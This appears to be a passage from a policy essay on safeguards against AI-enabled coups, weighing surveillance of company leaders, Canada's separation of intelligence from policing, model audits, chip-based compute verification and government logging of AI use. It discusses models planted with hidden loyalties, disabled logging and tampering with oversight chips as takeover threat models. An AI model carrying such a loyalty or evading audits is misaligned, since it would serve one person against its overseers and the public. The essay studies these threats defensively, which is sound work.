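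Suppose a predicate reduces the number of people watched from 300 to three, but only half of real plotters leave enough evidence to be put on the list in time. The agency would raise a false alarm about once every 17 years, and about 1 alert in 16 would be true. But d would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, which would halve the limit on a. The predicate would still be worthwhile if it cut a by more than half. That seems likely, because the president's agencies would have files on three people instead of 300.

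The Church Committee wanted agents to concentrate on imminent violence. That focus would be too narrow for an AI-enabled coup, because a plotter might give a model a hidden loyalty years before using it. Congress could make it a crime to plant a hidden loyalty, which would let agents investigate the act without proving that violence was imminent.

A judge's approval would lower a by blocking requests backed by little or no evidence. It need not cause much delay if agents could act first in an emergency and apply to the judge within two days, as they can with some criminal wiretaps. But in the Carter Page case, judges relied on what agents told them and approved all four applications. Approval would be a stronger check if a security-cleared lawyer could see the evidence and argue for the target. Neither the judge nor the lawyer could control what the president did with the information afterwards.

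A ban on direct reporting to the White House would address that problem. It would have stopped Lyndon Johnson's aides from simply asking for a file, although a president could still pressure an attorney general he had appointed. Agents would need to send their findings to prosecutors and record in writing any White House request about a named person.

The written record matters because distance from an agency can also protect politicians from blame. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Royal Commission on Inquiry into Certain Activities* says police officers told the McDonald Commission that they had informed their ministers of various activities. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and other ministers testified that they had not been told.

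If a plot were about to succeed, the president would need to know. An emergency warning system could be modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies set up in 1959 and which sends urgent intelligence to several senior officials at once. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC and proposes a similar system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities in a government project. A system for coup warnings could alert the president, a court and the leaders of both parties in Congress at the same moment, so that none of them could suppress the warning.

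Reports to both parties in Congress would be the most useful safeguard if the president were the plotter's ally, because the president's opponents would want to expose the plot. They could also notice if an agency was watching only his critics. The reports would need to include the number of people under surveillance, the reasons, and every White House request for information. If only the president's party received them, Congress might help him, as Hugo Black did when he seized telegrams from Roosevelt's opponents. Wider reporting would make leaks more likely, which could warn a plotter or embarrass an innocent person.

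Notifying targets after an investigation ended would let them sue and would make agents more careful. The Church Committee contrasted secret intelligence work with earlier, open abuses such as the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to criticise the government. Those abuses were serious, but the victims knew what the government was doing and could challenge it in court. Without notice, even well-connected people may dismiss a true complaint. Senator Philip Hart, a committee member, admitted that his children had told him for years what the FBI was doing and that he had assured them they were wrong.

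Notice would have little effect on d if it came late enough. Even then, it could reveal an informant or help a patient plotter who had escaped detection, so a judge would sometimes need to delay it. But if the agency could delay notice indefinitely on its own authority, the target would be no better off than without the rule.

An end date would prevent a temporary fear from leading to a permanent programme. It would have to cover both each investigation and the law that authorised the programme. The agency would also have to delete files it had no reason to keep, or the next president would inherit them. Monitoring that added 0.3 percentage points to the danger each year would add about 3 points over ten years, even if the yearly addition did not grow as the files accumulated. The disadvantage of an end date is that a plotter could wait for the programme to end.

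The safeguards can reverse the result even though they make monitoring less effective. Suppose a programme without them would stop 30% of plots but add 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of an executive takeover. It would fail the test, because the limit is 0.3 points. If the safeguards halved the share of plots it stopped but cut the added chance to 0.05 points, it would pass, as long as its other drawbacks were not too great. But it would then look much like the criminal investigations that American law already allows.

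### How Canada separated intelligence from policing

Canada tried another safeguard by taking intelligence work away from the police. Until 1984, the Security Service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, watched for spies and subversives. The government set up the McDonald Commission in 1977 after revelations that Security Service officers had apparently broken the law. A former RCMP commissioner and a former director of the Security Service testified that they had known subordinates sometimes did so.

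The McDonald Commission (1981) said that whether to separate intelligence from the RCMP was one of the most complex questions it faced. In its final report, it recommended a civilian security agency outside the force. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the commission also said the police should comply strictly with the law and be allowed to open mail only with a judge's permission.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) began work in July 1984. Its officers cannot arrest people. The law that created it defined its job, required a judge's warrant for intrusive methods, and set up an outside body, the Security Intelligence Review Committee, to check its work. Because Canada made these changes together, it is hard to tell how much separating intelligence work from arrest powers achieved by itself.

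For AI company leaders, separation would lower a, because an agency that collected information about them could not also threaten to arrest them. It might lower d too, because the two agencies would have to work together. Canada soon had an example of this problem, after a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada in June 1985 and killed 329 people. *The RCMP and CSIS*, part of a later government report, notes that both agencies were involved in the investigation from the start. CSIS had recorded a leading suspect's telephone calls but erased most of the tapes, so the police could not use them as evidence. A new agency's inexperience may explain some of this, but the episode supports the critics who fear that South Korea's recent reform will make spies harder to catch.

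After five years, the Security Intelligence Review Committee judged in *Amending the CSIS Act* that the law had "generally worked quite well". The committee was part of the system it was assessing, so its judgement is not independent evidence. But the committee had shown that it could restrain CSIS. In 1987 it criticised the service's counter-subversion branch for watching too many people who posed little threat, and the government closed the branch. This episode is the most relevant part of the Canadian experience because the branch looked for people who might undermine or overthrow the government.

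The reform did not prevent every abuse. In 2016 a federal judge found that CSIS had illegally kept data for about ten years on people who were not the targets of its warrants. The service still reports to a minister. A similar American agency would reduce the president's power over company leaders only if its reviewers had full access to its files and did not owe their jobs to the president.

### Inspecting the systems instead

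Much of the evidence of an AI-enabled coup would probably be in a company's own systems. An auditor might find a model that obeyed one person, an unexplained change to a model's training data, or logging that someone had switched off. The auditor would not need to know whom the chief executive met socially. A false alarm would also do less harm, because the auditor would then test the model again rather than search someone's private life.

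Model audits would look for hidden loyalties and dangerous abilities before a company relied on a model internally. Stix and colleagues recommend that each company set up a team and a separate oversight board to supervise internal use. The company would also describe each model's abilities and safeguards before staff used it. The main weakness is that auditors might still miss a hidden loyalty.

Computing records would help auditors find models that a company had not disclosed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could produce reliable reports of how much computing a company has used, how it has connected its chips, and possibly what data and methods it used in training. Auditors might also be able to test a model without receiving a copy. Any rules on chips could be narrow, because the advanced AI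 chips used in data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

Most of these tools still need research, especially on how to stop a rich company or a state from tampering with the chips. Records of computing use also wouldn't show progress that came from better software. An auditor could learn from them that a large training run had taken place, but not whose instructions the resulting model would follow.

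Outside evaluators could combine the two kinds of evidence and question staff. They would need protection from both the company and the president, because an evaluator the company could dismiss might avoid awkward findings, and one the president could dismiss might find problems only at companies he disliked. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block important decisions in a government AI project. She also wants a channel for representatives to speak on behalf of employees who wish to remain anonymous, and a plan for responding to an attempt to seize power from inside the project. Congress could apply similar rules to private companies.

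Unlike personal surveillance of company leaders, system oversight can also cover the executive. Forethought proposes that the government log its own use of AI and treat the logs as official records. Software would automatically report suspicious behaviour by AI systems to a court or a congressional committee. Forethought also wants stronger protection for national security whistleblowers, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to examine military and intelligence AI. If these measures worked, they would make an executive takeover less likely, and the term *a* in the break-even rule would be negative.

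These safeguards would be hard to enforce in secret programmes. Forethought acknowledges that legislators often lack access to these programmes and that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep the data. It sees the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as an opportunity to set conditions.

### How a president could abuse system oversight

A president could turn system oversight against a company without reading anyone's private messages, most easily by making a vague accusation. If nobody can prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, an official can always say he doesn't trust it or its maker, as the government did with Anthropic. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the same published tests for every company and letting a court review the results.

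Controlling the chips could be even more dangerous. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system in which chips would work only with a valid licence. This could help a government stop a dangerous training run, but a president who controlled the licences could shut down a company that refused to help him, or let a friendly company continue a project that would get its rivals into trouble. Splitting the power to issue and cancel licences among several bodies would make this harder, though it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

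System oversight can also turn into personal surveillance. Logs of AI use may contain a company leader's private thoughts, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless checks on chips could help governments spy on citizens and suppress legitimate activities. Auditors could limit this risk by keeping the logs inside the company, searching them only for specified kinds of tampering, and getting a judge's permission before identifying a user or reading a full conversation. A search this narrow would miss some plots. But if auditors could read everything and pass it to the White House, the president would have much the same information about a company leader as the FBI could have given him.
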